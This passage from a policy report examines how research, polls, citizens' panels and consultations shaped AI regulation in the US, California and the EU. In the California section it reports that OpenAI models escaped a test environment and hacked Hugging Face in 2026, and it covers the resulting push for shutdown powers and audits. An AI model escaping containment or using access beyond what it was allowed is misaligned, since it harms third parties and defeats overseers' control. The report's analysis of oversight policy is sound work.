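An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties by giving evidence to randomly chosen officials and comparing them with the rest. Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran such an experiment in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, working with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails offered expert information and others told a story. The researchers measured engagement, such as whether the legislator's office clicked on a link. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, even on such a technical subject.

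Clicking on a link shows interest, but the reader may still reject everything on the page. The experiment therefore covers only the first step towards influence, which is getting an official to look. Researchers often neglect this step and send a technical report on its own. The result also suggests that a private citizen's account of losing work to AI might get a legislator's attention as easily as a study does, although an agency would probably class the account as lacking substance.

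In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), Nathan Lee examined whether officials accept evidence once they have seen it. He surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings suited Republicans and others suited Democrats. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

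This result is more hopeful than Sabatier's theory would suggest. But a politician can answer a survey without political risk, while voting the same way might anger the party or a donor. Lee also chose findings that experts had already established, which AI safety researchers often can't offer. A legislator who accepts a settled finding may reasonably hesitate over a preprint that another laboratory disputes.

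The strongest evidence that research can change what a government does comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 municipalities in all. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with larger samples more but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that letters reminding people to pay their taxes are effective, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

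The effect is large relative to the effort involved, and it is influence in the strict sense because the other municipalities show what would have happened without the research.

It is also close to the best case for research influencing policy. Reminder letters are cheap, a mayor can order them without asking anyone, and no industry campaigns against them. The case met nearly all of Weiss's conditions for direct use: the decision was narrow, the right person received the finding, and it pointed to one clear action. Compulsory testing of AI models, by contrast, is expensive for some powerful companies and would usually need a new law. The closest match in an AI consultation might be a question of technical detail, such as which languages a required safety test should cover.

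### When several senders compete

The officials in these experiments heard one message at a time, but a rival message can cancel the effect of the first. In the earlier signalling example, one honest warning raised the official's belief that a system was dangerous from 0.30 to 0.63, above his threshold of 0.5 for restricting it. If the developer then submits an honest all-clear from an equally good and independent test, the official's belief returns to 0.30.

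He might trust the developer less, thinking that half of all developers would report an all-clear whatever they had found. One all-clear would then lower his belief only to 0.53, and he would still restrict the system. A second, from another company that tested the system and decided separately what to say, would lower it to 0.43, and he would not restrict it.

The researcher's study still affected the official's beliefs, since he would have put the probability of danger at 0.16 if he had received only the two companies' reports. But it did not influence his decision. An experiment that measures beliefs after a single message could find a large effect from her study, even though a contested consultation produced no change at all.

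These studies also differ from consultations in how much attention officials give the research. People who answer a survey have the finding in front of them, and the Brazilian researchers told mayors about their findings directly, but a consultation response may reach the decision-maker only as half a sentence in a summary. However, an official running a consultation has a decision to make on the subject, while a legislator who receives an unexpected email usually doesn't, so submitted research could be more useful than the email experiment implies.

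Researchers could run a closer test by giving officials a draft rule and a bundle of submissions, then asking them to revise the draft. They could randomly vary whether the bundle included a safety study, a company's reply to it or 200 copies of a campaign letter. They could also give some officials the submissions themselves and others only a summary. If the study changed the revisions of officials who read the submissions but not of those who read the summary, its influence was probably lost in the summarizing.

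### Researchers on taking part

Researchers who answer official calls for evidence don't always expect to change the decision. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University has answered several on AI. Its executive director called them noisy and a poor way to influence policy on controversial subjects or in very concrete ways. He thought a good submission was worth writing mainly because it made the centre known as a reliable source. Officials who already cared about the subject could then more easily justify spending time with its researchers, and the two groups could discuss the difficult questions in later conversations.

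To suit that aim, the submissions he worked on mostly summarised published research and made recommendations that few people would oppose. Occasionally they were meant to keep a contested idea respectable, for instance by pointing out that many experts thought human-level AI plausible at some point, on a very uncertain timeline. He wanted to counter people who dismissed all work on AI safety as deluded, and did not expect to prompt immediate action. His side rarely sent blunter submissions, so his experience is weak evidence about whether one could settle a contested question.

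The centre has had a good deal of access to policymakers. A United Nations panel received 108 submissions and invited six groups, one of which included the centre's researchers, to present theirs at an online meeting. A House of Lords committee that studied AI in 2017 and 2018 received 223 submissions and made three visits, to Cambridge, the BBC and the AI company DeepMind. Its report cited work by the centre and its partners, including a study of how people might misuse AI.

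One case may show more than access to policymakers. In 2016 the philosopher Huw Price, then the centre's academic director, sent his own submission to a House of Commons committee, mainly recommending a standing body under the government's Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor AI and advise on its long-term future. The committee invited him to give evidence, then recommended a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The government later set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body with an independent board.

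The order of events and the resemblance between the proposals both fit the idea that Price's submission mattered. But the three bodies had different homes and remits, and shared only the fairly obvious idea of a permanent group of advisers. The committee could also only make recommendations, so the government may have had its own reasons for acting. Crediting Price would require knowing how many other witnesses had asked for something similar and whether the committee was already considering it. The executive director himself accepted that influence of this kind is hard to prove.

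He also admitted that he couldn't separate the effect of the submissions from that of the Cambridge name, the researchers' publications and meetings that would have taken place anyway. A new group that copies the approach may therefore hear nothing after sending a literature summary that would have got a well-known university a phone call. The centre also chose these examples as successes when asked for evidence of its influence, so they don't show how often its submissions had no effect.

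Powell and McKelvey are less comfortable with the process. In *AI policymaking as drama*, they reflect on their own part in AI policymaking in Britain and Canada. They accept that consultations give experts a chance to contribute to public debate and policy, but they found that hype and a sense that AI is inevitable came to dominate the process, and they describe the expert's role as often ambivalent. If officials treat the spread of AI as settled, an expert who takes part can improve the details but also make the consultation look more open than it was. The Canadians who boycotted their government's 2025 consultation had a similar worry, though they also gave up the chance of being invited back.

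The access that researchers gain through a submission is hard for outsiders to study. The centre's executive director mentioned further meetings with policymakers and civil servants that he couldn't discuss openly, so some of the best evidence for his view is hidden in private meetings, as is the influence of companies. Researchers could make their own access easier to trace by publishing the date a department first contacted them, what it asked, and whether the official mentioned the submission.

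## Opinion polls and citizens' panels on AI

Giving public opinion more weight would probably help AI safety researchers more than hurt them, at least in the United States. Most Americans and most AI experts want the government to do more about AI. But the public worries much more about jobs than experts do, and a government can't learn from a poll which safety test to require.

### Where experts and the public agree

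In 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same questions to the U.S. public and to AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts. Pew recruited the adults through random samples of home addresses and found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Nobody has reliable figures on the whole profession, so the expert results describe only the people who replied.

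| | US adults | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | About 60% | 56% |
| Have little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
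| Are highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Are highly concerned about AI weakening human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Are highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |

The two groups disagree sharply about whether AI will benefit the country, but they agree that the government is more likely to regulate it too little than too much. Among the experts, 56% were hopeful about AI and 56% were worried about weak rules, so some must hold both views.

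Experts' opinions also varied by employer. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in business. A government that consults mostly company staff will therefore hear a more reassuring account than one that consults academics.

Probably few of Pew's experts were safety researchers, because the conferences also covered business, applications and social science. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain et al., 2025) doesn't include people losing control of AI systems among the specific worries it discusses. The survey is good evidence that experts and the public both want more oversight, but it doesn't show whether either group shares the fears that many safety researchers focus on.

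Experts and the public can also agree that the government should act but disagree about how soon. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares their views on AI systems that can have experiences, a narrower and more speculative subject. Large majorities of both groups rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems. But 66% of the public wanted regulation immediately, compared with 41% of AI researchers, and researchers were much more opposed to bans.

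People who want AI to slow down seem to have a similar idea of where it is heading to everyone else. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. People seem to disagree more about whether those advances are welcome than about whether they will happen.

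### Jobs, creative work and loss of control

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports on a survey of 4,260 researchers around the world in the summer of 2024 and compares some of their answers with British polls from 2023. Given a list of possible harms, researchers and the British public both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three. They differed much more on benefits. More than a third of the public thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers.

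Only 3.4% of researchers in the survey named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe, as their single biggest worry about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers, and want policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. The survey also counted closely related worries separately. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0% very advanced AI, 1.6% safety in general and 1.0% human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these make up 12% of answers, or somewhat less if some answers fell into several categories. The largest single category was malicious use, at 10.6%, which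 safety researchers also study. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

In September 2026 the pollster Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. This combined 73% can't be compared directly with the researchers' 3.4%, because people can be concerned about many things but can name only one as their greatest worry. A fair comparison would put both questions to both groups.

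In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) found that losing control of AI stood out among the fears of 330 Americans chosen to resemble the US population. The 100 influential people in AI they used for comparison talked more about regulation. But the researchers took those people's views from magazine interviews, so the two groups weren't answering the same questions.

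Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of Americans in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 39% of the experts surveyed in 2024 expected this.

People can want both jobs and safety protected. In an October 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, about eight in ten Americans said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two goals are more likely to conflict inside government, where a ministry with a small staff and time for one bill may choose to deal with jobs and leave the testing of powerful models for later.

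The evidence on creative work is less consistent. Loakman and Lin (2026) found in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* that 90% of public respondents, but only 64% of AI practitioners, opposed training models on public material without the copyright holders' consent. O'Donovan and colleagues found the reverse, with nearly half of academic researchers wanting companies to get explicit permission from creators, compared with 37% of the British public.

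Part of the explanation is that a quarter of the British public answered "don't know". Loakman and Lin also recruited people through university email lists, social media and a website for exchanging surveys. Their 212 public respondents were mostly European, and 30% worked in technology. The British poll is probably the better guide to what the general public thinks, though it is older.

### What a poll can tell a government

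The wording of a question can change the answer considerably. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar 63% for "too quickly". But Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, while only 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow. The polls were eight months apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference, but a minister who wanted to defend the current pace would have reason to prefer the AP-NORC figures.

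Polls that force people to choose between two goals can hide that they want both. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten voters favoured careful development, while two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. When AP-NORC let people rate each goal separately, nearly half rated competing with China as highly important.

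Roser deals with this problem by comparing five polls with different wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of people said they were equally concerned and excited, and only 9% were more excited. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good. All five polls still found more negative views than positive ones. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of earlier research by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), gives a less clear picture. It describes the evidence as mixed and notes that people in China and India were often more positive than people in the West.

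Polls also show much more agreement on whether to regulate AI than on how. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. But Fox News found voters split almost evenly over whether the technology industry, the states or Congress should oversee AI.

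"Regulation" could mean compulsory safety tests, protection for workers or limits on chatbots for children. A minister could cite the 65% in support of any of these. If she had already chosen one, this would be what Boswell calls substantiating use, except with a poll instead of a study.

A poll that asks only about AI can't measure salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others. Someone can tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival and then vote based on the price of food. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people's opinions on a subject don't translate directly into what they do. A government that ignored a widespread but weak concern might lose few votes.

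Data centres may be an exception. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that 65% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Data centres had also become prominent in the midterm election campaigns. Unlike the risk of losing control of AI, a data centre has a physical location, so residents can see it and attend a meeting about it. In the US consultations, too, most individuals who wrote in were worried about copyright or their livelihoods.

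Public opinion could give safety researchers political support even if officials don't read their work. In the United States, it would have pushed policy towards more oversight than was wanted by President Trump, who opposed slowing AI development for fear of China. But a legislator could satisfy much of the public's demand for control with a weak testing rule, because few voters could tell it from a strong one.

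### What people think after hearing the evidence

Citizens' panels are meant to find out what people would think if they knew more. In a citizens' assembly, organisers pick members partly at random and balance them by characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin and social class. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes three stages: members learn about the issue, hear from people with different views, then deliberate and vote on proposals.

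The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, organisers poll a random sample, give its members balanced reading material, put them in small discussion groups and let them question competing experts. They end by repeating the poll, rather than asking members to agree on proposals. Fishkin and his colleagues have often found substantial changes in average opinion, and sometimes less polarisation on complicated policy questions.

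A citizens' panel gives a safety researcher a much better chance to explain a result than a poll or a written consultation does. In the invented virus trial, panel members could ask whether a good written plan would have worked in a laboratory, and the developer's scientist could answer them directly.

In an early example from 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, helped run two citizens' juries in England on how AI systems explain their decisions. Each jury had 18 members, recruited to reflect the wider population, and lasted five days. The organisers chose the expert witnesses. Jurors then compared more accurate systems with systems that explained their decisions better. They preferred accuracy in medical cases, but gave explanations at least as much weight in cases such as hiring and criminal justice.

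O'Donovan and colleagues found that the British public generally cares more about explanations than AI researchers do. The jurors' medical choices were closer to the researchers' view, and hearing evidence may have changed their minds. But the juries and the poll asked different questions, so the comparison is only weak evidence of this. In 2020 the regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance that told organisations to consider the context when explaining AI decisions. This is consistent with the jurors' conclusion, but data protection specialists could easily have reached the same conclusion without them.

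In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held a larger panel, an online deliberation on deepfakes and forged media that used a platform from Stanford University. The ministry invited 200,000 randomly chosen people by text message, and about 450 took part. That July, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law requiring advertising platforms to verify who was behind their adverts. The panel may have helped, but four months is a short time to prepare and pass a law, and the government already had good reason to act against fraudulent adverts.

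In December 2024, vTaiwan, an open forum run by volunteers in Taiwan, held a smaller exercise, a workshop on AI regulation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) compares participants' views on five statements before and after they talked. Views on one statement moved closer together. On whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, only 30% changed their answer and opinion remained highly polarised. Sabatier would expect this, because people seldom give up beliefs about the proper role of the market.

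### Who picks the experts?

The organisers of a panel can steer it through their choice of witnesses and reading material, because members usually know little about the subject at the start. A government that wanted support for light regulation could invite witnesses who think the danger is remote, and a safety group could invite witnesses who think it is serious. Either panel might show a large change of opinion, so a large change isn't evidence of good deliberation. Organisers also decide which options members may choose between, which is why *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the results of deliberative polls as reflective opinions on constrained options.

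Defenders reply that a properly run deliberative poll has safeguards against steering. Organisers have the reading material vetted for balance, and members question experts who disagree with each other. A government can go further by letting rival groups choose some of the witnesses, publishing the full list and allowing members to call others. All consultations involve some steering, since officials write the questions, but a panel at least gives its members time to notice it.

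These safeguards work well when everyone agrees on what the sides are, but on AI risk people disagree about that too. If organisers chose 30 witnesses in proportion to researchers' greatest stated worries, only one would speak about existential risk. If they gave equal time to those who fear existential risk and those who dismiss it, the subject might take up half the hearing. Either arrangement could pass for balanced, but panel members would probably come away with very different impressions.

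Organisers could test how much the choice of experts affects a panel's conclusions by running two panels with the same question and different witness lists. If both reached similar conclusions, the choice of experts probably hadn't shaped them. If they didn't, the government would know to put little weight on either result.

Timing can limit a panel as much as its witnesses do. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that AI researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning more in later decisions about a technology than in early ones about its direction. A panel that meets only after a model is on sale can discuss how people should use it, but not whether the developer should have to prove it safe before selling it.

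### Three different samples of the public

Poll respondents, panel members and people who send submissions can give a government quite different ideas of what the public wants, even if they all answer honestly.

| Group | How people come to take part | What they know when they answer | What a government can learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poll respondents | A good pollster selects them at random | Whatever they already knew | How common a view is |
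| Panel members | Organisers invite people at random and balance those who accept | What they have read, heard and discussed | What similar people might think after hearing the evidence |
| People who send submissions | They choose to write | Anything from very little to the latest research | Which arguments and evidence exist, and who cares enough to send them |

A large number of submissions doesn't correct for self-selection. Suppose 60% of a country supports a rule and 40% opposes it, but opponents are ten times as likely to write in. Opponents will send about 87% of the submissions, whether the government receives a hundred or a million.

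Polls that anyone can join have a similar weakness, so Roser left them out of his comparison. In one such poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel.

Citizens' panels are partly self-selected. Taiwan's ministry sent more than 400 texts for every person who took part, and people willing to spend a day discussing deepfakes may be unusually interested in politics or technology. Organisers can balance a panel by age and sex, but they can't easily correct for that interest. Smaller panels also give less precise results. Even with a perfectly random sample, a vote would have a margin of error of about five percentage points for a panel of 450 and about 23 for a jury of 18.

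Panel members also become less typical of the public as they learn. Their conclusions suggest what other people might think after hearing the same evidence, but a minister who adopts their advice may still have to persuade voters, almost none of whom will have heard of the research behind it.

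## Four cases followed from consultation to decision

Following one policy from start to finish can sometimes show when officials first encountered an idea and who was pressing them to drop it, which polls and counts of comments can't. Between 2023 and 2025, the United States, California, the European Union and Australia consulted on questions that AI safety research bears on, and each then made a decision. US and Australian officials wrote the main documents, while California and the EU gave much of the drafting to researchers.

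### Open-weight models in the United States

In early 2024, a group of researchers wanted NTIA's consultation on open weights to focus on marginal risk, by which they meant how much an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology.

Twenty-one of them signed a submission dated 27 March 2024, which Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute at Stanford University, published online. It drew on a paper that some of them had released a month earlier, in which they reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse. For every kind except sexual abuse imagery of children, they found no persuasive evidence that open models added risk, because the studies skipped steps such as checking what existing technology allowed. The signatories told NTIA that it had too little evidence for a decisive recommendation, and asked for more research funding and possibly disclosure rules.

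NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) came out on 30 July and adopted the idea. A risk had to meet three conditions to count as marginal:

- It is greater for open models than for comparable closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

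The condition about future models isn't in the submission's definition, which suggests that NTIA's staff had worked on the idea rather than just copied it. The condition is also very hard to meet. The invented virus trial compared a chatbot with a search engine, but NTIA would also want to know whether an open chatbot helped novices more than a closed one, and whether the next open model would help more than the last. NTIA conceded that studies of released models reveal little about future ones, so researchers might be able to prove a danger only after someone had released the dangerous model.

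NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and be ready to act. This is close to what the researchers had asked for.

NTIA wrote that its findings rested "in large part" on public feedback. Aaronson (2025) concluded nearly the opposite in *Talking to a Brick Wall*. She found that NTIA publicised the consultation mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks, that few people without a direct stake replied, and that NTIA never explained how the comments shaped its advice. When she asked to interview the staff, NTIA scheduled a call for October 2024 and then cancelled it.

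Aaronson goes too far when she writes that the report contains no details of the public response, since one footnote quotes 17 commenters in support of marginal risk. All 17 are organisations or groups of specialists, though most of the comments came from individuals. Both verdicts can therefore be right, because officials listened to organised commenters with ideas they could use but gave private citizens little sign that anyone had read their letters. Many of those citizens supported open models, so they still got roughly the policy they wanted.

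The footnote is good evidence that the submission was acknowledged, but the dates make its influence harder to establish. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, spoke about the consultation on 21 March, six days before the researchers sent their submission. Aaronson quotes him as saying that NTIA had "already learned" the importance of marginal risks, which is more specific than Aaronson and Moreno's later account implies. The submission can't have been the source of that lesson, although the researchers' February paper or a conversation with one of them might have been. In its February notice, NTIA had also asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models, so officials had part of the idea before any comments arrived.

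An official who counted the 17 commenters would have overestimated how many had thought of the idea independently. The passage that NTIA quotes from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group also appears, word for word, in the submission from the 21 researchers, which NTIA quotes separately. Another commenter, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the idea to the February paper.

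Companies had good reason to like the idea, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Meta and Microsoft endorsed it. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, used it to argue that the evidence did not support government restrictions. The software company Databricks wanted open weights allowed even for the most advanced models. OpenAI made the main argument on the other side. It supported both open and closed releases but noted that keeping its own models closed had let it fix risks it discovered later.

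The best rival explanation is that NTIA would have left open models alone whatever the researchers sent. Davidson had launched the consultation in December 2023 saying he wanted to maximise the value of open-source AI while minimising its harms, and most commenters agreed with him. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encouraged developers to release open models. Since the policy continued despite the change of government, it probably didn't depend on one submission.

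The wider public might have chosen differently. Aaronson cites a 2023 online poll of 1,128 people in which 47% opposed making powerful models open source, 23% supported it and 30% didn't know. The question summarised both sides and mentioned biological weapons, which may have pushed some people towards opposing it. Still, the size of the gap suggests that NTIA's commenters were keener on openness than the public. If NTIA had followed the poll, it would have overruled most of the researchers and companies that wrote to it.

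The researchers have a stronger claim to have influenced how officials reason about AI risk. Within a year and a half, an official report in California advised policymakers to make marginal risk central to their thinking, citing both NTIA's report and the researchers' own papers. Weiss expected ideas to take many years to spread this way. This one spread faster, largely because Rishi Bommasani, a contact for the submission to NTIA, was also a lead writer of the California report.

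### California's veto and its second attempt

California's legislature passed a much stricter AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Its main provisions would have required the largest developers to have outside safety audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency, and would have made their legal liability for harm clearer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

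Several of the largest AI developers opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, also opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* quotes his objection that it "could give the public a false sense of security" by covering only the most advanced models.

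Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for a report on how to govern such models. Their working group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments through an online form. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published on 17 June.

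They took no position on any bill. They mainly argued that companies knew far more about their models than anyone else did, and that the state should require enough disclosure and independent checking to correct this. They cited both Bommasani's earlier article on evidence-based AI policy and the critical reply by Casper and colleagues, and they took up the point on which the two were closest, that good rules can produce the evidence later rules need.

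The group received over 60 submissions, with universities, industry and civil society each sending at least a quarter of them. Bommasani and colleagues describe the criticisms by theme without naming who made them. They also list what they changed, which NTIA did not do. Some commenters complained that the draft never precisely defined a reportable incident, and others pointed to the cost of reporting. The final version put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that officials wouldn't receive more reports than they could handle. Commenters disagreed about whether the law should use the computing power used in training to decide which models it covers, and the group strengthened its case against using that measure alone.

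The group attributes its revisions to the feedback, its own further review and the speed of events. Some changes clearly came from events. The final version added evidence on dangerous abilities, such as a test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Nobody outside the group can say how many of the other changes it would have made without the submissions.

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in early 2025. The first version included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. After the draft report came out, Wiener thought its recommendations might influence the bill, according to the nonprofit news site CalMatters. In July, about three weeks after the final report, he added requirements for large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed SB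 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The table compares the report with both bills and with a further set of proposals from November 2026.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert report (2025) | SB 53 (law since 2026) | Proposals of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety practices | Yes | Recommended | Yes | Independent checks against state standards |
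| Testing or audit by outsiders | Compulsory audits | Recommended, with legal protection for testers | Not required | Compulsory, by licensed auditors |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Recommended | Yes, for employees | Extend to contractors and former employees |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Recommended, with a narrow definition at first | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
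| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No recommendation | Not required | The state could order it |

SB 53 provides the strongest before-and-after evidence of the four cases. The bill changed soon after Bommasani and colleagues published their report, in the direction they recommended, and some of the details match. They wanted compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) says that both companies and the public can report incidents under SB 53. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates every year, much as the group had advised.

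The Office of the Governor of California called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the law adopts key elements of the report. But Newsom had commissioned the report after a controversial veto, so he would have wanted to present the new law as its result.

The table also shows the best reason to doubt the report's influence, which is that nearly everything in SB 53 had appeared in some form in SB 1047, a year before the report. Before the group had finished, legislators in Illinois and New York were also considering bills to make developers publish safety plans. The report may have helped legislators choose which parts of SB 1047 to revive, but it did not give them the idea for SB 53.

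Industry's objections explain that choice at least as well. KQED headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Bommasani and colleagues had argued that testing by outsiders was essential because developers alone can't fully understand their models' risks. But SB 53 left out the earlier bill's provisions on third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The remaining provisions mostly required disclosure, and many large developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. If the research alone had determined what the bill required, some requirement for outside testing would probably have survived too.

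Legislators also departed from the report by tying some duties to company size. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The group had thought general measures of company size were usually a poor guide to risk, because a small firm can build a powerful model.

### California after the attacks of 2026

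Newsom reversed his position on audits and shutdowns within a year of signing SB 53. In July 2026, in one of several such incidents, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 required reports only of incidents involving death, injury or an actual catastrophe, so campaigners wanted a lower threshold that would cover such hacking. The experts had recommended this narrow definition as a starting point and advised regular reviews of it, but it was now one of the law's main weaknesses.

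On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. The ideas he asked them to consider included auditors based inside the laboratories and a kill switch whose reliability outsiders would verify, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The order also sped up two laws he had signed that year, which set standards for organisations that check AI systems and created a register of auditors.

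Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the four experts who advised on the recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November. Two of them had contributed at earlier stages, Alondra Nelson by signing the researchers' submission to NTIA and Gillian Hadfield by reviewing the draft of the 2025 report. The recommendations include compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development, power for the state to order a shutdown, and power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

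One proposal is visibly linked to testimony. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. They may well have taken this from the hearing, but the idea could also have come from financial auditing, where people have made the same complaint for decades.

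Haas's theory fits this episode well, because a shock left officials unsure what to do and they turned to experts who already had proposals. Newsom also had political reasons to act. The public was alarmed, the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, and he was widely expected to run for president. The Attorney General had sued OpenAI two days before the recommendations came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the attacks were not purely a rival influence to research, because safety researchers had warned that models might escape human control. An official who changes his mind when something of the kind happens is responding to evidence, even if he ignored the same warning in a report.

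By early December 2026 the recommendations had not become law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Cuéllar, who had co-led the 2025 report and was now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the attention to independent evaluation on the company's behalf. His later job illustrates how few people work on this subject and how easily they move between advising governments and working for AI companies, though it is not evidence that the report was biased.

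### The European Union's code of practice

The EU went further than California in letting researchers write the rules. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Legislators added these provisions late, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that they left much of the detail open. The EU's usual standard-setting bodies couldn't supply that detail quickly enough, so the Act called for a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the law.

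The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on reducing the most serious risks, and Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on three drafts, published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version was due in May and came out on 10 July 2025.

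Safety researchers wanted developers of the most capable models to test for specific catastrophic risks and to let qualified outsiders check the results. The final code includes both ideas. It requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control. It also asks for independent outside evaluation, but exempts models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and developers who search for a qualified evaluator but can't find one.

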